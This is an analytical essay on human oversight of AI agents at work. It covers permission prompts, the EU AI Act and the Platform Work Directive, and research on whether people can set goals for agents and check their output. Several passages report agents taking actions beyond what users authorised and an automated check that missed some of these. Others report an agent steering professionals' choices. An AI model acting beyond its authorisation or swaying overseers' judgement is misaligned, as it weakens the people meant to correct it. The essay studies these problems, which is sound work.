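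Users were far less compliant when the agent showed them a plan for the work, rejecting 39% of plans. Perhaps they read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them, or perhaps they have opinions about how to do the work but not about most single commands. This shows that the same people who click through permission prompts will use an override when they care about the question. It doesn't show that they catch more errors in plans, because a rejected plan isn't necessarily faulty.

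In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic conceded at the time that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been carefully reviewing every action. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

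### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to make decisions about staff. It requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) makes the organisation using the system responsible for giving its overseers competence, training, authority and support.

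None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in an overview by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines*.

| Duty under the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices; measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | In force; the literacy duty is now weaker |
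| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An insurer that buys its software in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties as long as the design does not change significantly.

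Even then, the Act might not help the claims handler check the AI's decisions. Its list of high-risk uses covers insurance only for pricing and risk assessment in life and health policies, so it probably doesn't include an AI that drafts decisions on kitchen-floor claims. Software that monitors handlers and scores their performance probably is on the list, because the list includes systems that evaluate workers. The insurer would then have to assign someone to oversee the monitoring software, but it could still give handlers only ten seconds to check a refusal drafted by the AI.

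The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and platforms can't dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. Only a human may decide to suspend or terminate an account. If a platform locks a rider out, it must give written reasons by the time the decision takes effect. The rider can request a review, and the platform must respond within two weeks.

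| | Article 14 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Yes, for the assigned overseer | Yes, for the platform's overseers; workers can request a review |
| Sequence | No | No |
| Pace | No | No say, but a ban on undue pressure |
| Method | Slightly, since the overseer may choose not to use the system | No |
| Goals | No | Some, through consultation of workers' representatives |

Article 14 therefore directly protects hardly any of the four kinds of control. It requires that overseers know about over-reliance, but not that they see the file before the AI's answer or have a set amount of time to review it. Its most specific rule on checking covers remote biometric identification, where two competent people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A strict regulator could still argue that ten seconds is too short to oversee a system "effectively".

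The directive goes further on pace and goals. Its ban on undue pressure, which protects platform workers' safety and health, could limit an app's countdown but doesn't give riders a say in it. Platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or substantially changing them, and platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the reasonable costs of an expert to help the representatives. Consultation gives riders a voice in what the app rewards, but the platform still decides.

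Few riders can rely on these rights so far. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four of the 27 met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by the day before. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). A directive takes effect mainly through national law, so riders elsewhere generally can't enforce it against a private platform yet. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported.

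### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. He also argued that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch the mistakes.

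The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch these errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. If IBM had not been able to rely on doctors for this, it might have had to test the system more thoroughly before hospitals used it.

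Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. Under this proposal, as summarised in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of the algorithm, and a democratic body would have to review and approve it. For a private insurer, a regulator would presumably have to replace that body. Before launch, the insurer would have to show that its AI is good enough for claims and that handlers given ten seconds catch planted errors.

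One reply is that the AI Act requires oversight in addition to a sound system, not as a substitute for one. Article 14 concerns risks that remain after a supplier has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy. Another reply is that regulators can test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The insurer would pass a checklist because the reject button exists, and Green's criticism would then apply in full, but it would probably fail an experiment.

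Overseers who catch few errors are also better than none, provided that everyone knows how few they catch. A handler who stops 14% of wrong refusals still helps the customers in those cases. The insurer does harm when it describes that handler to customers and regulators as the reason its AI is safe. Green's point about legitimacy still holds despite these replies, because a company has little reason to look for evidence that its overseers are failing.

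### Who takes the blame

The person with the override may also take the blame for the system. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and in Elish's comparison, the operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its maker, even though the operator had little control over it.

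The handler with ten seconds is in this position. When a newspaper reports that the insurer refused a widow's claim because of the word "corrosion", the record will show that a named handler had the chance to reject the decision and didn't, but it probably won't show that the handler had only ten seconds.

Sometimes the operator deserves blame. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Investigators criticised the driver's distraction but also found that Uber's design did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention. People find it hard to keep watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and Uber could have expected that. Blaming both is reasonable, but a company can shift most of the blame onto the driver if nobody examines its design.

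Customers need someone to answer for a decision, which is a good reason to have a contact person with real authority, as the Platform Work Directive requires. But that need doesn't justify giving the role to the person with the least control. Whoever chose the ten-second limit had far more influence over the widow's refusal than the handler who failed to stop it.

The directive's protection for overseers helps with only part of this problem. It should protect someone at a platform who annoys a manager by overriding too many suspensions, but someone who approved a bad suspension because they had forty others to review that hour may find that protection harder to claim.

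### Feeling in control

Felt control is how much control people think they have, and effective control is how much their choices can affect the outcome. Experiments on both show that they can differ.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts for money, using either their own judgement or a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. Many more chose the model if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and the amount they could change made little difference. Those who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and thought better of the model. They made better forecasts too, because the model was usually more accurate than they were.

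So a very small amount of control can make people much more willing to use an algorithm. That is useful if the algorithm is good, but such limited control is a poor safeguard. Suppose the insurer lets handlers change the AI's proposed payments by up to 5%. They will probably like the AI more, but if it proposes to pay £41,000 against an invoice for £4,100, they can reduce the payment only to £38,950.

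Felt control does partly track actual control, though. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues studied it using a simulated aircraft task with different autopilot settings. When people deliberately cause something, they tend to perceive the action and its effect as closer together in time than they really are. Psychologists use this compression as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of making something happen. The compression weakened as the autopilot did more, and participants' own ratings of their control followed a similar pattern.

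The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people wanted to use a system, while Berberian and colleagues measured how strongly people felt they had caused an event. A handler could be glad to have the reject button and still feel, after 38 claims, that the software did the work. Neither study tested whether people could catch errors.

### Wellbeing and oversight may need different things

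These results suggest that wellbeing depends on how much control people feel they have, while oversight depends on how much they actually have. Most job-stress research fits the claim about wellbeing, since it measures how much control workers believe they have.

There is a little direct evidence from workplaces with AI. *Reclaiming humanness in AI-mediated workplaces* (2026) reports two survey experiments with employees in the United Arab Emirates. In the second, with 480 people, a sense of control over decisions was associated with greater wellbeing, and the link was stronger where there was accountability for the algorithm. Feeling in control may benefit people more when they also know that someone will answer for the system's mistakes.

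A supervisor's override doesn't give the worker any control, felt or effective, so it probably matters for the worker's wellbeing who holds the override. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge otherwise identical workplaces in which human supervisors, an AI or both monitored safety. Compared with human supervisors, the AI lowered expected job satisfaction by 0.15 standard deviations, and the combination lowered it by 0.12. Expected meaningfulness fell by 0.11 in both cases. These are small effects in imagined workplaces, but they don't support the idea that a human in the loop makes AI monitoring much more pleasant for workers.

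Oversight requires effective control, because feeling in control doesn't stop a letter from being sent. But people also need to feel some control. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to be right. A handler who has the time, the file and the authority to stop a letter won't do so if they don't believe the insurer will back them up.

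An employer could still conclude that buttons and sliders that change very little are a cheap way to look after wellbeing. The confirm-or-override design that Passalacqua and colleagues recommend for motivation could become such a button if the insurer kept the timer. This would be dishonest, and people would eventually find out. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants made their forecasts in short experiments, so their satisfaction doesn't tell us how people feel about a nearly useless power after a year.

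How soon people discover that a control doesn't work depends on why it doesn't work. Suppose the software quietly restores every decision that a claims handler rejects. A handler who rejects the software's decision on 3% of 38 claims a day does so about once a day, and will probably notice within a week or two that refusals they rejected are still going out. Colleagues will soon hear about it, and people are then likely to be angrier than if they had no override button.

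But if the button works and the handler has too little time to use it well, they may not notice a problem. The wrong refusals they let through look the same as the right ones. Most customers who are wrongly refused give up, and another team may deal with the few who complain. In the pathology experiment, people under time pressure relied more on the AI but were just as confident. A handler could spend years feeling in charge of decisions they hardly influence, and find out only when a newspaper reports one and the insurer looks up who approved it.

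The insurer could let handlers find out sooner and with less harm by planting errors and privately telling each handler which ones they missed. This would make some of them feel worse, at least for a while. But a handler who learns on Friday that they missed four of the week's five wrongly refused test claims would have good evidence that they need more than ten seconds.

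## Keeping the goals and delegating the rest

A common proposal would remove the ten-second button by having people set the goals and check the results, while AI controls the sequence, pace and method of the work in between. On Monday morning, the claims handler writes a page of instructions for an agent, such as to give customers the benefit of the doubt when two plumbers disagree and to ignore missing receipts below £50. The agent then decides 120 claims, choosing its own order and method. In the afternoon, the handler reads the decisions, sends back the bad ones and releases the rest.

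The proposal rests on four premises:

1. People can state their goals well enough for an agent to act on them.
2. People can check the results without having done the work.
3. Checking can keep up with what the agents produce.
4. Setting goals and checking results is satisfying work.

The first three concern oversight and the fourth concerns wellbeing, so the proposal could succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, an insurer might catch every wrong refusal but keep no handler longer than a year.

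### The case for delegating

Managers already set goals for people and delegate the rest. The head of an insurance claims department who asks a colleague to clear the backlog after a storm doesn't dictate the order of the files, but is still seen as being in control.

In 2007 Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman argued that people should be able to delegate to automation as flexibly as they delegate to a capable subordinate, and they proposed a "delegation interface" for doing so. Their prototype, Playbook, was named after a sports team's book of rehearsed plays. A captain can call a play in a word because everyone knows its steps, but can also change one player's part. Similarly, someone planning a mission for uncrewed aircraft could name only the goal, add a limit such as an area to avoid, or specify individual steps. This works only if the person and the machine share a model of how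 the task breaks down into smaller and smaller parts. Miller and Parasuraman expected this flexibility to keep people's workload manageable and improve their awareness of the situation.

The best feature of a delegation interface is that people decide each time how much to hand over, so they can take back control over method whenever they want. The handler could delegate the simple claims in one sentence but tell the agent to telephone both plumbers whenever their reports conflict. The common proposal leaves this feature out, because the insurer decides in advance that the handler controls only the goals.

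Delegation has gone furthest in software companies. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Following the same people rules out the explanation that the most productive employees were the first to adopt the tools. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that software engineers' commits, the saved changes to a program, rose fivefold in six months. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted Claude Code's automatic permission check ship about 25% more sets of code changes. All these figures measure quantity and come from a company that sells the tools.

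A better argument for delegation comes from how people's supervision changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code users who signed up after September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work that end when the agent finishes, asks something or is stopped by the user), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

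According to Anthropic, new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach would be sensible, since people who approve dozens of prompts in a row soon stop reading them. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases).

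The data count against the idea that people who give an agent more freedom have stopped paying attention. But they don't show that experienced users are better supervisors, because nobody counted the errors those users missed. Anyone who found the agent unreliable would also probably have stopped long before 750 sessions, so the people who get that far are a selected group.

They also show that most of these users were working differently from what the proposal describes. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a user who can give a new instruction every minute or so still has plenty of control over the order and method of the work. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and agents have improved since. Even so, developers' use of agents they steer frequently is weak evidence for leaving an agent alone for hours.

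Huang and colleagues reached a similar view in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), after observing and surveying experienced developers. The developers valued agents for making them more productive, but they kept control of their software's design and implementation and used their expertise to steer the agents. So these professionals, who seem to show that people can keep the goals and delegate the rest, also kept much of the method.

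### Goals that nobody wrote down

No written goal is complete, as the agent that refused claims over a £30 bucket and mop showed. The first premise depends on whether someone finds the gaps before they cause harm.

Agents reveal some of the gaps by asking questions. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in another 13%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude categorized the reasons, so the exact shares may be imprecise, but they suggest that people regularly start an agent before they have decided what they want. That does little harm if the agent then asks and the person thinks about the question.

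People may not think much about a decision if the agent has already recommended an answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Analysts doing such work have to decide what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence, and often more than one answer is reasonable. The experimenters chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent and chosen between two options, they would have matched it about half the time.

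The analysts didn't necessarily make mistakes, because the agent's option could be as reasonable as the alternative. The experimenters also set the task, and the analysts might have held firmer views about their own projects. But the random assignment is strong evidence that the agent influenced them, because it rules out the explanation that the agent and the analysts had recognised the same better option.

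Deciding what to measure is part of setting the goal, so a person who lets an agent choose the measure also lets it decide part of the goal. Suppose the insurer's head of claims asks an agent whether the office refuses too many customers. The agent suggests counting the refusals that are later overturned on appeal, and the head agrees because this sounds reasonable. The count is reassuringly low, but only because most wrongly refused customers never appeal. An experienced handler would have suggested rereading a sample of refused claims, which would have revealed many more wrongful refusals.

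The first premise therefore holds when people can say beforehand what counts as done, such as when a program must pass a fixed set of tests or a payment must match an invoice. It also holds fairly well when small batches let people revise the goal as they go. It fails when the standard is a matter of judgement and the agent can suggest it. People then need to regain some control over sequence. If the head of claims writes down what to measure before asking the agent, they will already have a view to weigh against its suggestion. The experiments on turn order suggest this would make people more independent, though not necessarily better at telling good suggestions from bad.

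### Checking work without having done it

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the most direct test of how involved people need to be. In the study, an AI agent first wrote a step-by-step plan for a task and then turned each step into an action in a simulation, such as transferring money or booking a flight. The 248 participants worked with the agent on six everyday tasks. Some could edit the plan, some could correct each action before and after it happened, some could do both, and some neither.

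The researchers gave everyone the same six task descriptions from an existing dataset, so they all had the same goals. The groups differed in whether people could change the sequence and method in the plan and whether they could override the agent's actions. The group that could do neither came closest to the proposal, since its members only judged whether the plan and the result were right.

| Correct results | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Plan and actions |
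|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchanging currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (correct plan, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Across all six tasks, the differences between the groups were too small to be statistically clear. On individual tasks, involvement helped when people could change the part that was wrong. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one of them unless somebody split the step. In the trip task, the mistake came later, when the agent picked an itinerary, and only people who could correct its actions could fix it. In the alarm task, there was nothing to fix, and people who edited the plan made it worse.

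People would therefore do best to step in only when the agent has made a mistake, but they were bad at recognising when it had. The currency plan could not work as written, yet 80% to 89% of people who couldn't edit it trusted it. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans mislead people. Editing the plans didn't make people significantly better at telling good plans from bad on any task, and on the alarm task they became worse.

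People judged the final results a little better. When the researchers excluded cases in which editing had spoiled the plan, about 65% of judgements were right in all four groups. For the trip to Japan, however, more than half of the people who left everything to the agent accepted a trip that didn't match the request, even though they could compare the two. People who had more experience with automatic assistants or tended to trust technology were slightly worse at judging results.

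These findings are awkward for both the proposal and the objection that people learn to check work by doing it. People who edited plans and corrected actions were no better judges than those who only watched, although a few minutes of editing is a poor substitute for years of practice. The proposal needs people to be good at checking, and here they were wrong about a third of the time on tasks that required no special knowledge.

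The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early language model that made mistakes today's agents would rarely make, so the accuracy figures are out of date. People may not have become better at judging plans, though. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are probably harder to spot. The analysts who followed Claude Code's random preferences in 2026 were professionals working with a far more capable agent.

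Some mistakes show only in the method used to reach a result. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) describes 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. In one example, recounted in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu, a chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. A forecast like that can have correct sums and believable totals, so someone has to check where the numbers came from to find the error.

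Workers may also have to explain a decision, which takes more than confirming that it is right. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors still made the final decision, but the bank employees passed on loan decisions that an automated system had made and had to explain them to customers. Lee and colleagues call this an asymmetry between accountability and authority, because the worker answers for a decision that the system made. A claims handler who releases the agent's refusals could be in the same position. They may be able to confirm that a refusal fits the policy but not to explain to the customer why the agent relied on the second plumber and not the first.

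The second premise holds for results that people can check against a test or a known answer, and for many qualities they can judge without knowing how to produce them, such as the politeness of a letter. It fails when a wrong result looks like a right one, as most wrong refusals do. People then need to regain some control over the method. They should be able to see the evidence the agent used and tell it to investigate differently. They should also be able to decide some claims themselves, partly because they may otherwise lose the skill that checking requires.

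At one law firm in the Huxiu account, AI now drafts some of the documents that junior lawyers used to write, so the juniors review the drafts with senior lawyers to develop their judgement. This might teach them what a good draft looks like sooner than writing alone would. But it depends on senior lawyers who learned by doing the work, and the firm will eventually need to replace them.

### More output than anyone can read

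If people don't have enough time for proper checks, some of the work goes out unchecked. By August 2026, Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that even non-technical employees would need half the working week just to read everything their agents produced. If a proper check takes twice as long as a reading, checking everything would take the whole week.

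Employees responded with what the researchers call meta-work, which includes monitoring agents and building tools to show what the agents are doing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person.

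Anthropic concluded that human attention is now the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the researchers never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This is a good objection, because a tool can sit idle without its user being a bottleneck. An agent that waits until its handler has time to read its work leaves the handler in control of the pace. Waiting becomes a problem when customers are waiting too, or when a manager sees the 80% as waste.

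People are also less involved in more complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to find. In Anthropic's data from companies that build their own agents on its models, people had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible, which is reassuring for most users. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which an agent that decides insurance claims would do routinely.

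The people who direct the agents sometimes leave the checking to others. Some employees in the *Working with AI* interviews sent colleagues long AI-generated documents that people called "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of instructions for the IT team. Huxiu describes messages that take a few seconds to send and more than ten minutes to understand. The sender appears very productive because the extra work falls to someone else. At the insurer, a handler who releases 120 decisions after a quick look could shift work to the complaints team in the same way.

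The third premise holds if something other than the agent's speed limits the volume of work, such as the number of claims customers file, or if automatic tests can do most of the checking. Otherwise, people need to regain control over their pace. This means that the agent's decisions wait until someone calls them up, and that the person chooses how many agents to run at once. Staff don't really have this control if their employer ranks them by how busy their agents are.

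### What kind of job it leaves

The fourth premise has the weakest evidence on both sides. In Huang and colleagues' study, experienced developers generally liked working with agents, but they had kept much of the control over method, so their satisfaction doesn't show how people feel without it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but this could be because they enjoy it or because their employers expect it. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people, it found both hope and concern about how AI was changing their work. A year later, an Anthropic employee described "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible".

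Supervision can also be tiring. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people involved in planning reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those involved in the agent's actions reported more effort. On average, keeping more control over the method brought no clear gain in accuracy. In a 2026 survey by researchers at the Boston Consulting Group, people whose work with AI required close oversight reported more mental fatigue, while people who used AI to take over routine tasks reported less burnout. Both can happen in the same job. For example, a handler whose agent writes the letters may feel less burned out overall but be mentally tired from reading decisions.

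A survey can't establish causes, so the fatigue might come from demanding jobs that happen to involve a lot of AI. But checking AI's work may well be tiring in itself, as watching a machine is.

How people feel about their job also depends on what their employer does with the information that agents produce. *Working with AI* claims that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched, as Cawley (2026) reported in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* for the technology site TechRadar. For example, Huxiu describes supervisors who used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to ask people on the spot why their efficiency had dropped. At Anthropic, work done in unlogged meetings and private messages has become "invisible, confusing, and discouraged", according to its workforce report.

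The interviews also suggest why workers might hide what AI does for them. One executive found that employees wouldn't say how much time they were saving, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. They had reason to expect that the company would otherwise take those hours. Among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% directly helped employees and only 1% gave them more rest, according to Huxiu. The interviews covered companies that had already chosen to buy Claude, and they can't show how common any of this is. Still, they reveal a weakness in the proposal. A handler who delegates the order, pace and method of the work gains free time only if they have some say in the target. If the target rises from 38 claims to 120, their day will be as full as before.

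A national survey from Finland complicates strong claims about AI and wellbeing, good or bad. In *AI and Worker Well-Being*, Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) analysed the answers of 5,742 employees and found no systematic link between how intensively people used AI and how satisfied they were with their jobs. Those who used AI themselves did report more work engagement, meaning enthusiasm, energy and enjoyment of being absorbed in the work. This link was strongest among people who said AI was an essential part of their job.

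Most earlier studies from other countries found either that satisfaction rises with AI use, or that it rises with moderate use and falls with heavy use. Many inferred people's AI use from their occupation or relied on reviews that employees chose to post online. The Finnish survey used direct questions and a representative sample, so it is better evidence for Finland at that time. Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's high level of trust and strong safety net may soften the effects of new technology, so the result might not hold elsewhere.

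The survey's data end in 2023, when hardly anyone supervised agents. Only about 9% of employees used AI, and the question covered everything from chatbots to machine translation. Just 99 people said it was entirely true that AI was essential to their work. For a group that small, the margin of error around average satisfaction is about 0.2 standard deviations either way, large enough to hide effects of the size that most workplace studies find. Bryson and colleagues warn that having so few users makes links hard to detect. The result is a good reason to doubt that ordinary AI use transforms job satisfaction, but it leaves open whether supervising a dozen agents would.

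A more basic problem with comparing people who use AI to people who don't is that the users may be happy because their jobs were already good before the AI arrived. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, surveyed 2,257 employees and found that those with more autonomy and more varied work were more likely to use AI. Most of the researchers work for technology companies, and they surveyed the employees only once. But the pattern is plausible, because people need some freedom to try out a new tool. Having better jobs to begin with could also explain the engagement in the Finnish survey.

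The fourth premise is therefore most believable for people like the experienced developers, who choose their projects, step in when they want to and still do the parts they care about. It is much less believable for a handler who reads 120 decisions a day to meet a target someone else set, with a dashboard that records every pause. That handler would need a say over pace, to decide when to check and when to stop, and over method, to keep some claims to work through from start to finish. They would also need a real say in the goals, including what happens to the time the agent saves, because the proposal is meant to leave people the goals and this handler would have written only the instructions.
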